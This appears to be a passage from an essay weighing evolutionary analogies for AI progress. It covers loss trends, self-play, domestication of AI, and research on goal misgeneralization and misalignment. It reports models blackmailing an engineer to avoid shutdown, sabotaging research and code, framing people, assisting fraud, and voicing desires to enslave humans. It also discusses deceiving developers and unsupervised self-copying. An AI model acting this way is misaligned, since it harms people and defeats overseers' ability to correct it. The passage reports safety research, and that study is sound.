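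Those three measures consist heavily of mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The fourth showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not concentrated on. We would expect this pattern if abilities improve fastest where training rewards them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers also began to let models use more computing power per answer at about the same time, which could have caused some of the acceleration.

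The target did change in this case, although Christiano doubted that it changes in this way for the field as a whole. Developers wanted useful systems both before and after 2024, but they found a new way to reward usefulness, which improved some skills much more than others.

### Has progress been smooth?

Pretraining optimises prediction more directly than anything else, so if Christiano's principle is right, loss should have improved smoothly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the first rate and less than eleven months at the second.

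The fitted line bends without jumping, but extending its first part would still have given a badly wrong prediction for 2026. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI's sample of text is small, and its newer models divide text into tokens differently. Ord also points out that recent models train on more code, which could make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov's results make that last explanation less likely, because they were similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text.

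Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to loss and not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and some objections. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it omits the reinforcement learning stage. According to oaoage's summary, he also objects that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. If Ivanov's estimate carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at best halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress by less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

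Broader measures have risen in small steps. Epoch AI's index combines 37 tests, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The best model's score on it rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, in eight increases of at most 2.8 points each. Most of the scores have a margin of error of about two points either way.

Scores on a single test can rise much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar puzzle environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November the best AI scores were many times higher.

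A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this. In the model that Epoch AI uses to combine mathematics tests, the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On a typical question with a difficulty of 5, a model with an ability of 0 succeeds 0.7% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% at an ability of 3, 88% at 7, and almost 100% at 10. Someone who saw only the test scores would think that most of the progress came between 3 and 7.

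Nobody observes "ability" directly, so Epoch AI infers it from test scores by assuming a curve of this kind. Combining dozens of tests also smooths out jumps in any one of them. The smooth index therefore doesn't show that true progress is smooth and that the tests distort it. Christiano's forecast depends on usefulness, which may behave more like a single test, since a proof with one wrong step is often worth little.

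AI's mathematical ability seemed to jump in October 2026, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and 27% were solutions of special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the most powerful version of ChatGPT. Publishing everything on one day made the advance look more sudden than it was. Even so, Yudkowsky (quoted by thezvi) seems to be right that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

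Apart from the jump in 2024, the broad measures so far fit the forecast of progress without great leaps, though the pace has varied. They were also little help in predicting when a particular ability would arrive, and a company or government may care more about one ability, such as breaking into computer networks, than about the average of 37 tests.

### Skills from competition

Machine learning can also test whether competition between learners produces abilities that are not directly rewarded. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams of simulated agents played in a space with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if the seekers could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. The agents received no reward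 for touching the boxes or ramps.

Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then began locking the ramps out of reach before they hid. The seekers next learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. In response, the hiders started locking the boxes too.

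One team's gain was always the other's loss, so the average score across both teams stayed at zero and could not show any progress. Average fitness in the model of social competition was even more misleading, because it fell while ability rose.

The skills were only partly general. On three of five new tasks involving memory and handling objects, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and performed better in the end than agents that started from scratch or had trained through curiosity-driven exploration.

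Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a language model in *SPIRAL*. A small model played simple two-player games against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Training only on a simplified form of poker improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, more than it gained from imitating 25,000 games by expert players. *SPIRAL* attributes the improvement to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected gains. But pretraining had already exposed the model to a lot of mathematics, so the games may have taught it to use abilities it already had.

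These experiments make it more plausible that winning contests could have raised general intelligence in primates, but they do not support the view that only contests could have done so. A model can practise on checkable mathematics problems without a rival, and that kind of training has produced far larger gains.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Choosing between finished models resembles natural selection more closely than gradient descent does, because developers make many variants, discard most and build on the rest. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process will favour selfish AI systems. Models vary, some spread more than others, and new ones inherit features from old ones, so they meet the conditions for natural selection. Among living things, selection usually favours those that look after themselves.

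Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have often kept aggressive dogs from reproducing, so selection has favoured meekness. The argument they are answering defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but its conclusion holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. AI development is some way from the typical Darwinian case. Companies copy ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it slightly, and they can partly foresee what a change will do. Above all, people decide which models to keep. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and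 AI systems meet that test.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them for lethality, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. AI systems could also "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, which Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks would be very dangerous. If AI systems instead designed their own successors, foresight would still guide selection, but it would no longer be human foresight. Kaplan wants shared measures of progress in order to avoid that kind of self-improvement without human oversight.

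The comparison with breeding answers the claim that competition between companies must make AI selfish. It is less reassuring about deception, because a capable model might work out what its developers want to see and show them that. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. But a model could also deceive its developers to protect an ordinary goal, acquired in training, that it couldn't achieve if they retrained it. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside at the start because it doesn't depend on natural selection. It is still the more pressing worry, and whether it is realistic depends on what goals training produces.

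### Do trained goals carry over to new situations?

The first clear experiments used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles well, but it was heading for the wrong place. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use.

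This closely resembles the way people's taste for food or status can outlast its benefit to their fitness. In training, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward, so nothing favoured the goal the researchers intended. When they put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the failures became much less common.

Language models can generalise in a stranger way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and does not mention them. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems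 to have learned something about what sort of character would write such code unasked. The agent in the coin game could not have generalised this way, because it had no concept of a malicious character.

Anthropic has tried to use this tendency to make models safer. In 2025 it found that models across the industry sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Claude, Anthropic's own model, from doing this. They gave an older version of Claude a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

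| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The small effect of the first set is surprising, since every example showed the right behaviour in almost the same situation as the tests. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. These examples were the least like the tests, yet 3 million tokens of them did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Quality also mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit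 Anthropic's statement of its values.

The two approaches also differed on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the advice-trained model did best on the audit's overall measure. A developer who looked only at the original three tests might have mistaken a model that had learned to behave in one kind of story for a safe one.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to Claude's early safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and included few examples of an AI acting on its own. They think that when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on pretraining and continued the scene as a science fiction story about a scheming machine. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's values and on stories about well-behaved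 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, so changing the training target does not always undo what an earlier stage instilled.

In the ratings stage, keeping only the examples that scored well with the model that imitates human raters gave worse results than the first set in the table. The researchers think this model's scores were a poor measure of how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

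Evolution is a good guide to the coin game, where the agent learned from rewards alone and kept the first rule that worked. It is a much poorer guide to Claude, because a language model, unlike an ape under selection, can learn from reasons why some behaviour is good, and those reasons can affect what it does in situations that its training left out. Developers can also look for the gaps and train again. They had not found them all by mid-2026, when *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting on their own, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.
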